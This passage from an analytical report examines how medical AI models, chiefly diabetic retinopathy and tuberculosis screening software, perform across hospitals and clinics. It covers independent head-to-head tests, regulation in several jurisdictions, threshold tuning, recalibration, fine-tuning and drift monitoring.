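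Human graders found retinopathy in 27% of the eyes they could judge. The first system reported it in 89% of eyes, the second in 26% and the third in 21%. Published sensitivity ranged from 59.7% to 97.7% and specificity from 14.3% to 96.0%, which implies that the first system found nearly every diseased eye but cleared only one healthy eye in seven. A clinic using it would have had to refer almost everyone. The abstract gives a different range for sensitivity, 60% to 80%, which excludes this system. Duggal and colleagues name the three companies but do not say which system belongs to which company, so a buyer cannot tell which product to avoid.

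They chose the third system, which had the highest specificity but a sensitivity of 68.4%, so it missed almost a third of diseased eyes. The FDA had set a sensitivity benchmark of 85% for IDx-DR, but the Indian test was harder in one respect, because it counted even the earliest stage of retinopathy as disease. Over the next four months, the company trained the software to grade severity, detect macular oedema (swelling at the centre of the retina) and recommend referrals. An optometrist then used it on 343 patients at a community health centre in rural Punjab between February and June 2022.

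| Task | Sensitivity, 2021 | Specificity, 2021 | Sensitivity, health centre | Specificity, health centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any retinopathy | 68.4% | 96.0% | 99.6% (as published) | 64.7% (as published) |
| Retinopathy that needs referral | Not tested | Not tested | 78.9% | 98.1% |
| Macular oedema | Not tested | Not tested | 26.5% | 99.7% |

The published sensitivity of 99.6% cannot be right. The software reported retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders in 189, so sensitivity could be at most 66%, even if all 124 reports were correct. The counts fit a sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 99.6%, so the published sensitivity and specificity were probably swapped. The published predictive values, 87.4% for positive results and 98.3% for negative ones, also fit the counts only if they are swapped.

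Duggal and colleagues attribute the apparent rise in sensitivity to the extra training, and the apparent fall in specificity to patients with cataracts. If the figures are swapped, sensitivity for any retinopathy was about 65% at the health centre, compared with 68% before the changes, and specificity was slightly higher than before.

The software also accepted most of the photographs that human graders could not read. The graders judged 50 of the 686 eyes ungradable, including 21 in patients with cataracts. The software rejected only four of the 50, and none of the 21. A patient with a cataract needs an eye doctor even without retinopathy, so a result of "no retinopathy" could do harm. The Thai nurses described earlier had the opposite problem, because their software rejected photographs they could read.

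Of the 343 patients, 64 received a referral. A month later the researchers reached 28 of them by telephone, and nine of those had followed the advice. The study counts all nine as having seen an ophthalmologist, but also reports that five went to facilities without eye services. Of the 19 who had not gone, 11 cited the harvest, the most common reason.

### Head-to-head tests in the United States, England and Tanzania

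In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (2021), Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues compared competing retinopathy systems on a much larger set of images, 311,604 from 23,724 US veterans screened in Seattle or Atlanta. They included every image, whatever its quality. According to Retina Today, they had graders reassess a random sample of 7,379 images to check the original diagnoses.

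The seven systems' sensitivity for retinopathy that needs referral ranged from 51.0% to 85.9%, and their specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. These results were worse than those the companies had reported from their own tests, as Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) point out in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* names the five companies that supplied the systems: Eyenuk, Retina-AI Health, Airdoc, Retmarker and OphtAI. But at the companies' request, the researchers did not reveal which results belonged to which product.

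For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 companies and tested eight systems on 1.2 million images from 202,886 visits to North East London's screening programme. Companies had to agree to be named in the published results. Every patient had received eye drops to widen the pupils. The software ran on a secure server, and the companies could not see the graders' diagnoses. They had first received 6,268 sample images to confirm that their software gave the same results on the server, according to an earlier methods paper by Rudnicka's team.

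All eight systems flagged between 95.8% and 99.5% of visits with the most dangerous disease, proliferative retinopathy, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. They differed much more in false alarms. Software from NEC flagged 98.7% of visits that needed a referral, but also 69.5% of those that did not. MONA flagged 84.2% of visits that needed a referral and 13.5% of those that did not.

A false alarm does less harm in London than it would in many clinics, because the programme intends to send flagged images to a human grader. In a clinic without graders, it can send the patient to a hospital. The test also counted a visit as flagged if the software found any retinopathy, however mild, or could not read the image, so some of the "false alarms" came from people with mild disease.

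Three of the eight systems were also tested in Tanzania. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026) describes a comparison of four products on 2,068 photographs of 689 people from a regional screening programme in Kilimanjaro. The table shows the results for the three products tested in both places. The sensitivity figures include patients whose photographs human graders could not judge.

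| System | Sensitivity, London | Sensitivity, Kilimanjaro | False alarms, London | False alarms, Kilimanjaro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remidio (Medios AI) | 80.3% | 93.7% | 19.1% | 29.7% |
| MONA | 75.2% | 89.5% | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| OphtAI | 83.5% | 83.9% | 25.5% | 21.0% |

OphtAI had the highest sensitivity of the three in London and the lowest in Kilimanjaro. Remidio's sensitivity in Kilimanjaro was almost 10 points higher than OphtAI's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance, since 379 of the patients there needed a referral. The companies may have supplied different versions or thresholds for the two tests, and the patients also differed greatly, with 55% needing a referral in the Tanzanian sample compared with 12% in London. Whatever the cause, a Tanzanian clinic that used the London results to pick the most sensitive of the three products would have chosen the wrong one.

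Some comparisons are too small to be useful, or not fully independent. In *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening*, Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues (2024) tested the algorithms on photographs from a handheld camera, which makes the study relevant to clinics. But with 156 patients, the Hoeffding margin for accuracy is 11 percentage points, too wide to rank 21 algorithms. Some of the researchers worked for Optomed, the camera's manufacturer.

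A ranking also depends on which errors a programme most wants to avoid. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compares IDx-DR with a competitor, RetCAD, on the same patients. IDx-DR was set to avoid missed cases, even if that meant more false alarms, while RetCAD balanced the two more evenly. The better choice for a clinic depends partly on how many referrals the nearest hospital can handle.

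### What regulators require

Regulators can require representative evidence because they control access to the market. In practice, their requirements about test sites are fairly loose.

In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 1,357 authorised AI devices by December 2025. It also cites an analysis of the 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024. Only 2.4% of the devices with clinical studies had data from a randomised trial, so the share among all the devices analysed was no higher than that.

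Retinopathy software has better evidence than most clinical AI. IDx-DR was tested in a primary care trial, and AEYE-DS in three pivotal studies, two of which used a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* reports sensitivities of 92% to 93% and specificities of 89% to 94%.

The product that dropped out of the Indian study had FDA approval, which did not guarantee good results elsewhere. Approval covers a particular intended use, which can include particular cameras, so it may not have covered the low-cost Indian camera.

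China had approved about 142 AI devices by September 2025, according to *人工智能医疗器械应用及发展研究报告* (2026), a report by Tsinghua University and APACMed, an association of medical technology companies. More than 86% of them were in class III, the highest risk class. The official review criteria for deep-learning software that supports clinical decisions, *深度学习辅助决策医疗器械软件审评要点*, focus on data quality, how well the algorithm generalises and the risks of clinical use.

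China's 2022 registration guidance for AI devices goes further than most regulations on data collection sites. Under the guidance, developers should, as far as possible, collect data from several institutions in different regions and at different tiers. They can also support their performance claims with results from a third-party test database. A separate 2022 standard sets requirements for the documentation and quality of datasets and a method for assessing them, as *行业标准《人工智能医疗器械 质量要求和评价 第2部分: 数据集通用要求》解析* explains.

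Even a large third-party database reflects only the institutions that supplied its data, and the wording "as far as possible" does not require anyone to include a village clinic. Formal trials are more restricted. Under rules issued in 2017, only hospitals at or above the top grade of the secondary tier could host device trials, which excluded community health centres and village clinics. A developer could therefore meet the requirement for trials at several centres without testing any patients in primary care.

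Clinics may get more practical help from the product description. For software that detects lung nodules on CT scans, Chinese guidance requires manufacturers to state the limits of use, including the setting (check-up centre, outpatient department or ward), the patients' age and region, the type of scanner and the radiation dose. A clinic can compare these limits with its own patients and equipment before buying.

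In the European Union, diagnostic software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation. For all but the lowest-risk products, a designated private or public organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's evidence. The regulation requires clinical evidence for the intended use but sets no minimum number of test sites. All eight systems in the London test were invited because they held, or were seeking, a mark in the same risk class (IIa), but their false-alarm rates ranged from 13.5% to 69.5%.

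The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems. According to Mukundan and colleagues, Articles 9 and 10 cover testing, data governance and whether data suit their context, while Articles 13 to 15 cover information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 10 is the most relevant to clinics because it requires datasets to take account of the geographical and functional setting where people will use the system, as far as its intended purpose requires. A company that sells a model to general practices but has only hospital data could struggle to comply.

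These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

The APACMed and Tsinghua report describes AI Airlock, a programme in which the British regulator lets companies try out products in the National Health Service (NHS) under controlled conditions when no established standard exists. This produces local evidence. But the regulator also plans a simpler route to market for some devices that already have American or EU approval, which would rely on evidence from elsewhere.

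### Central testing or testing by each hospital

The London test is the most developed example of independent assurance in this field. The NHS Transformation Directorate and two charities, the Health Foundation and the Wellcome Trust, paid for it. Rudnicka and colleagues state that the funders had no role in its design or analysis. The researchers now want to host approved algorithms centrally, so screening centres can send in images and receive results in the patient's record, according to The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation*. Shanghai's plan for medical AI in 2025 to 2027 includes a centre for third-party testing.

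Other schemes are each run by a single hospital system. Stanford HAI reports that Stanford Health Care now assesses every new AI tool under its own framework, FURM, and that a Stanford group is working to make the framework available to other health systems. Even if the framework is free, using it takes resources that a large academic centre has but a clinic with one doctor does not.

Central testing can measure sensitivity more precisely than a single clinic can because it has more cases. The London data contain 24,479 visits with disease that needed a referral. If those visits were independent, the Hoeffding margin for sensitivity would be 0.9 points. A clinic that screened 1,000 people with diabetes might find 65 such cases, which gives a margin of 17 points. The larger sample also supports separate results for subgroups. EyeArt, Eyenuk's system, flagged 33% of Londoners aged 45 to 59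 who did not need a referral, but 56% of those aged 75 or over. A clinic with mostly elderly patients can use the second figure to plan for more false alarms.

A shared test also allows a fair comparison of products, which separate company studies do not. Cleland and colleagues want such tests to become the norm, with a performance standard set in advance, a published list of the companies invited, and a new round of testing when new versions appear. Several of them also worked on the London study, so they are recommending an approach they helped to develop. Each new round would need some new images, because companies that keep receiving scores on the same images can gradually tune their software to them.

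Taking part is usually voluntary, and many companies decline. Eight of the 25 invited systems took part in London, but IDx-DR and Google's system did not. In the Tanzanian comparison, four of the 26 systems that researchers first identified took part. Companies can have good reasons to stay out, but if those with weaker products are less willing to take part, the published results will be better than the market average. Health services could reduce this problem by buying only products that have been through an open test.

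The main argument for local testing is that a central test covers only part of what happens in a clinic. The London test's estimates are precise for London's patients, cameras and dilated pupils, but even with a margin of error of 0.9 points, they could not have been used to predict how the products would rank in Kilimanjaro. To estimate how much results vary between clinics, a central tester would need images from many of them (see the earlier discussion of prediction intervals).

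A central test on stored images also cannot detect problems with rooms, staff or internet connections. In the Indian study, poor control of lighting and an unreliable power supply initially made 26% of images ungradable. Darkrooms, sturdier equipment and other changes reduced that share to 4.4%. A two-week pilot before the software went to the health centre also showed that it needed a better internet connection and had to return results faster. Over the four and a half months there, agreement between the software and the graders on image quality rose from a kappa of 0 to 0.74, probably because the optometrist was learning to take better photographs. A test in the first month alone would therefore have produced much worse results than one in the last.

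## Adapting and monitoring a model at the clinic

A model that does badly in a clinic's local test may still be usable, because the clinic or the developer can often adapt it. The table lists the main remedies in order of how much local data they need.

| Remedy | Local data needed | Can repair | Cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Scores alone to control the number of referrals, diagnoses to control sensitivity | Scores that are all too high or too low | Wrong ranking of patients |
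| Recalibrate the predicted risks | Predictions and outcomes, including a few dozen cases of the disease or more | Wrong risks, including those caused by prevalence shift | Wrong ranking of patients |
| Fine-tune the model | Hundreds or thousands of labelled cases | Unfamiliar images, and some concept shift | Inputs the clinic does not record |
| Retrain on several tiers | Labelled cases from many hospitals and clinics | Covariate shift, when some kinds of patient were rare in training | Inputs the clinics do not record |

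### Moving the threshold

Tests of two small image models show when a new threshold is likely to be enough. Vaussenat, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroPlast*, trained one model on X-rays of children in Guangzhou to detect pneumonia, and the other on images from Vienna to distinguish seven kinds of skin lesion. They then tested both, unchanged, on images from other countries.

On X-rays from Qatar and Bangladesh, the pneumonia model had a sensitivity of 99.4% but a specificity of only 59.4%. Its AUROC was 0.949, compared with 0.996 in Guangzhou. The model still ranked most patients correctly, but its threshold was too low for the new images. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a higher threshold would give a sensitivity and specificity of about 88% each. In a clinic where 2% of patients have pneumonia, that would raise the PPV from 5% to 13%. These figures are rough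 estimates, because the researchers did not try a new threshold. No threshold could restore the 97.9% accuracy from Guangzhou, because the model ranks patients less accurately on the new images.

The skin model found 45.2% of melanomas in the Vienna images but only 18.6% in images from Barcelona. The study reports no AUROC or melanoma specificity for Barcelona, so the cause of the fall is unclear. In Vienna, specificity was 97.0%, which implies an AUROC of about 0.89 on the same bell-curve assumption. If specificity rose to 99.5% in Barcelona, the AUROC would be 0.88, and a lower threshold would recover nearly all of the loss. If specificity stayed at 97.0%, the AUROC would be only 0.76. To find 90% of melanomas, the model would then have to flag about 60% of all other lesions, compared with about a third even in Vienna, and it would need retraining.

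*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the threshold of RetCAD, a retinopathy product, for 1,716 patients at a specialised diabetes centre in north-eastern Germany. RetCAD scores each eye from 0 to 5, and the manufacturer treats scores above 2 as moderate retinopathy or worse. The researchers also tried the threshold that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and a much lower one chosen by hand.

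| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (manufacturer's) | 70.4% | 93.9% | 369 |
| 1.02 (highest sum) | 86.9% | 82.7% | 564 |
| 0.1 (chosen by hand) | 93.6% | 69.1% | 766 |

The lowest threshold reduced missed severe cases from 13 to 2 but doubled referrals. Two-thirds of eyes scored between 0 and 0.1, so a small change in the camera or lighting could push many healthy patients over that threshold. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same patients, which makes the results look slightly too good.

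These sensitivities exclude 98 patients whom staff could not photograph without dilating their pupils. The published figures imply that 46 of them (47%) had retinopathy that needed referral, compared with 17% of the patients with photographs. If those 46 count as missed, sensitivity at the lowest threshold falls from 93.6% to 79.9%. The model can't score patients without a photograph, so a clinic has to refer them whatever threshold it uses.

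A clinic can make this adjustment only if the product reports a score. IDx-DR, which the researchers tested on the same patients, reports only a category.

### Local thresholds for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis programmes have more experience than most with local thresholds. Software scores a chest X-ray, and people whose X-rays score above the threshold give a sputum sample for laboratory testing. The Stop TB Partnership warns that no single threshold gives the same results for every product, software version and use. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises against using the same threshold everywhere, according to *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* reports that WHO wants programmes to choose a target sensitivity and set the threshold with local data.

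*Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* is a toolkit for setting a threshold locally through a formal study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method for programmes that lack the time and staff for such a study. The example comes from Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, where radiologists had referred 224 of 641 people, or 35%, for a sputum test. The project ran the software on the same 641 X-rays and found that the 224th highest score was 27 out of 100. It set its starting threshold slightly lower, at 25, to miss fewer cases.

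After two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, and the laboratory could handle only 35%, so the project raised the threshold to 28. The project based that decision on 88 people, too few to show that the true referral rate was above 35%. Eight months later the project raised the threshold again, to 32. The share of people referred fell from 33% to 25%, and the share of tested people who had tuberculosis rose from 15% to 17%.

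This method is practical for a clinic because it needs no diagnoses, but it controls the laboratory's workload, not sensitivity. If a new X-ray machine lowered everyone's score by the same amount, the method would correct the threshold. But if the machine's images hid signs of disease, the method would still refer the planned number of people, and more of them would not have the disease.

*Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports estimates of sensitivity and specificity at different thresholds, based on 52,835 people screened in Uganda near health facilities and in busy public places. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.5, estimated sensitivity was 79.1% and specificity was 94.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9% but reduced specificity to 83.6%. Setting separate thresholds by age and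 sex raised sensitivity only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9% at the same specificity.

### Recalibrating predicted risks

A new threshold changes who gets a referral, but the predicted risks stay as wrong as before. Recalibration corrects them by fitting a straight line on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the model's predicted risk and p′ is the corrected risk. The intercept a raises or lowers all the risks, and the slope b makes them more or less extreme. The prior-odds correction for prevalence is the special case in which b is 1 and the two prevalences determine a. Applying the formula to a model's raw scores is called Platt scaling.

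*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports that a model predicting patients' deterioration had a calibration slope of 0.71 and an intercept of −0.36 after six months in use. If both numbers come from the same fitted line, a predicted risk of 90% should be corrected to 77%, 50% to 41%, and 2% to about 4%.

As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps patients in the same order of predicted risk, so AUROC does not change. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) therefore recommends recalibration when only the calibration has shifted, and retraining when the model has become less accurate or less useful.

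Estimating the intercept requires fewer cases than estimating the slope because the intercept depends mainly on how many patients turned out to be ill. But with only 15 cases, chance alone could make the corrected risks too high or too low by a factor of about 1.7. Estimating the slope also requires patients with a wide range of risks, and a clinic with mostly healthy patients has few at high risk.

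### Fine-tuning and retraining

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on local cases, so it can change how the model ranks patients. Developers often retrain only the network's last layer, which leaves fewer numbers to estimate from a small sample. The project using phone photographs of the cervix and the Boston health-record model show how much lost performance fine-tuning can recover, but the first had images of up to 350 women for training and the second had about 7,000 local admissions. With 15 cases, the model would mostly learn the peculiarities of those patients.

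*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training models to predict whether patients on general medical wards would die within two weeks. The study covered seven Toronto hospitals, five academic and two community. Training on data from all seven raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both types of hospital. At the community hospitals, training only on community hospital data raised it by 0.05, a difference too small to separate from chance.

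Fine-tuning the model on more data from community hospitals made it steadily worse at academic hospitals. A developer who adapts a model to clinics should therefore keep the original version for hospitals. More data did not always help, since the best model at one academic hospital was trained without the data from another.

In Toronto, models trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but the reverse was not true. This is encouraging for moving models from leading hospitals to primary clinics. However, both types of hospital treated inpatients and had the same blood tests, unlike most primary clinics.

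Retraining on data from several tiers can also teach a model to recognise the hospital instead of the disease, as happened with pneumonia detection. To prevent this, developers need data from both sick and healthy patients at every tier, in similar proportions or with weights that correct the imbalance.

### Training a model to ignore the hospital

Training for invariance tries to make a model learn only the patterns that hold everywhere, which would reduce clinics' need for local data. In the earlier comparisons that Subasri and colleagues cite, such methods often did no better than ordinary training, which minimises the average error over the pooled cases. They also helped little with health records, but have shown more promise in imaging, as with the prostate MRI models described earlier.

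A more recent method did better on health records. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Learning Clinical Representations Under Systematic Distribution Shift*, trained a "practice-invariant" model at three hospital systems and tested it at a fourth. A second network tried to identify the hospital from the model's embeddings, and training rewarded the model for making this difficult:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{pred}}+\gamma R-\lambda L_{\text{site}}$$

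L<sub>pred</sub> is the error in predicting the patient's outcome, and L<sub>site</sub> is the second network's error in identifying the hospital. R measures how much the best final classifier would differ between hospitals. γ and λ set the weights of the last two terms.

At the fourth hospital, the average AUROC across three tasks was 0.842, compared with 0.819 for ordinary training. The average gap between predicted and observed risk fell from 5.5 to 3.9 percentage points. Performance at the training hospitals did not decline. A simple classifier could identify the correct hospital for 40% of the embeddings, down from 72%. Removing the L<sub>site</sub> term eliminated about half of the gain in AUROC, and removing R eliminated about a third.

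The evidence is still thin, because the paper reports results from only one held-out hospital and gives no confidence intervals. The method also assumes that local practice affects what the record contains but not what happens to the patient. That assumption is doubtful for two of the three outcomes, readmission and deterioration, because a hospital's discharge policy affects who returns and prompt treatment prevents some patients from deteriorating.

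Differences in prevalence cause another problem. Suppose half of the training cases come from a hospital where 30% of patients are ill, and half from clinics where 2% are. Someone who knew only whether each patient was ill could guess the source correctly 64% of the time by assigning the ill to the hospital and the healthy to the clinics. An embedding that contains no information about the source must therefore also lose some information about the disease. Weighting the cases so that prevalence is equal at every source would avoid this problem.

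### How many patients a clinic needs

Whatever the remedy, the clinic has to check the result on patients who played no part in the adjustment. If the true sensitivity is about 90%, estimating it to within 6 percentage points with 95% confidence takes

$$n=0.9\times0.1\times\left(\frac{1.96}{0.06}\right)^2\approx 96$$

diseased patients. At a prevalence of 2%, the clinic has to test about 4,800 people to find them. If 20 suitable patients come each week, this takes more than four and a half years. Hoeffding's bound, which holds whatever the true sensitivity is, would require 512 diseased patients, or about 25,600 people. Specificity is much easier to estimate, since 98 of every 100 patients are healthy.

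Clinics can pool their patients' data to estimate the model's sensitivity. Twelve clinics with 400 patients each would have only about eight cases each, but 96 together. The pooled sensitivity applies to a particular clinic only if the twelve have similar patients, equipment and staff. If the true sensitivity averages 90% across clinics, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the 95% prediction interval for another clinic has a lower limit of about 77%.

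Enriched sampling reduces the number of diagnostic tests. The clinic tests everyone the model flags but only a random sample of the others, and gives each person in the sample a larger weight to account for those not tested. In the earlier example, the model flagged 1,114 of 10,000 patients, of whom 134 were ill, and missed 66 ill people among the other 8,886. Testing all the flagged patients and 1,000 of the others would take 2,114 diagnostic tests instead of 10,000. But the sample would contain only about seven of the missed cases, so the estimated sensitivity would be close to the true 67% on average but could range from roughly 54% to 88%.

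The method depends on testing a random sample of the people the model did not flag. Sung and colleagues took no sputum from the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1. They assumed that one in 1,000 of them, or about 44 people, would have tested positive, compared with the 382 who did test positive among those tested. If the true share were three in 1,000, the estimated sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 would fall from 89.9% to 74.5%. A clinic can also add diseased cases from a hospital to its sample, but this assumes that the clinic's cases are as severe and look the same.

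A silent trial, which hides the model's predictions from staff, still requires diagnoses to check them against, including for people who seem healthy and go home. For the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, outcomes typically took from one day to eight weeks to reach the records. The results of a silent trial may also not hold once staff start to use the output, because it can change how they work. For example, a nurse can take a better photograph when imaging software rejects the first one. Within weeks, however, the trial can show how many images the software rejects, how many patients it would flag and which inputs are missing.

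### Alarms that need no diagnoses

A model that passes these tests can still become less accurate when patients, equipment or procedures change. Monitoring software can compare recent inputs with those from a reference period before anyone knows the diagnoses. A common test uses the maximum mean discrepancy:

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(u,u')]+E[k(v,v')]-2E[k(u,v)]$$

Here u and u′ are two patients from the reference period, v and v′ are two recent patients, and k measures how similar two patients' data are. If the two periods have the same distribution, patients are as similar across periods as within them, and the result is zero. An alarm sounds when the measured value is larger than chance would normally produce.

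*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) tested alarms for data drift on 239,235 chest X-rays from three hospital sites in Mississauga, Canada. The best alarm checked for changes in both the images and the model's outputs. It detected the arrival of COVID-19 after some delay, although the model's average AUROC for 14 findings barely changed.

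An alarm therefore shows that the inputs have changed, not that patients are at risk. If a clinic starts to see more young people and the model works well for them, the alarm may sound although accuracy has risen. It is more dangerous when accuracy falls without an alarm, which can happen if doctors change how they define or treat a disease but the inputs stay the same. Some alarms also occur by chance. A weekly test at the usual 5% level produces two to three false alarms a year on average.

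Small clinics may not have enough data for this kind of test. When Kore and colleagues gradually increased the share of men, samples of 500 images never triggered the alarm, and samples of 4,000 triggered it only after an increase of 40%. A clinic that takes 50 X-rays a week would need about a year and a half to collect 4,000.

Counting flags and rejected images is simpler but has the same limitation. If a model normally flags 11% of patients, the monthly rate at a clinic that tests 100 people a month can range from 5% to 17% by chance. Clinics that use the same equipment and software could detect smaller changes by combining their counts.

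### Models in use over several years

Subasri and colleagues applied a similar alarm, which used only the model's outputs, to the records of 143,049 patients from the seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, it detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, one for heart failure and one for clots. These changes reduced the model's accuracy, and AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. But when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test for heart damage, the alarm detected no shift.

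The researchers also simulated daily use from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating the model after an alarm worked better than updating it at fixed intervals, and better than leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. The best version used data from the previous 60 days. Training for longer made the model overfit and forget what it had learned. The researchers appear to have chosen these settings using data from the same 18 months, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere.

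Kopanitsa studied four models that a large healthcare organisation in Russia had put into use and left unchanged for 18 to 24 months. The table gives each model's results before use, in the first six months and afterwards:

| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
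| Bad outcomes, from CT and MRI scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

For the first two models, calibration worsened within months while AUROC hardly changed. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in patient demographics. A clinic can count missing and late inputs on the day they occur, without waiting for diagnoses.

Some of the apparent decline may have occurred because staff acted on the models' warnings and prevented some of the bad outcomes. That would lead the models to predict too much risk on average, as all four came to do. Kopanitsa acknowledges this feedback, but the study cannot measure it.

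*Longitudinal Model Shifts* found much less decline. The researchers trained models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on older records from two German hospitals, then tested them on records from up to four later years, ending in 2021. AUROC did not change significantly for any of the six models. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at one hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the other.

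Even so, staff at the first hospital would have noticed a difference. The sepsis model would have raised an alert for 11.9% of patients in 2018 and 17.2% in 2021, although the share with sepsis was the same. The researchers concluded that the models had not become less useful, based on a measure called net benefit:

$$\text{net benefit}=\frac{\text{true alerts}}{N}-\frac{\text{false alerts}}{N}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

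N is the number of patients and t is the risk at which the model raises an alert. For sepsis, t was 2.67%, so in the formula about 36 false alerts count as much as one missed case, and 53 extra false alerts per 1,000 patients count as much as about 1.5. A clinic with one nurse might weigh false alerts and missed cases differently.

The German models also had an easier test than the Russian ones. They ran on stored records and made each prediction at the end of the hospital stay, when nearly all the data had arrived, so neither late inputs nor staff acting on alerts could affect their performance.
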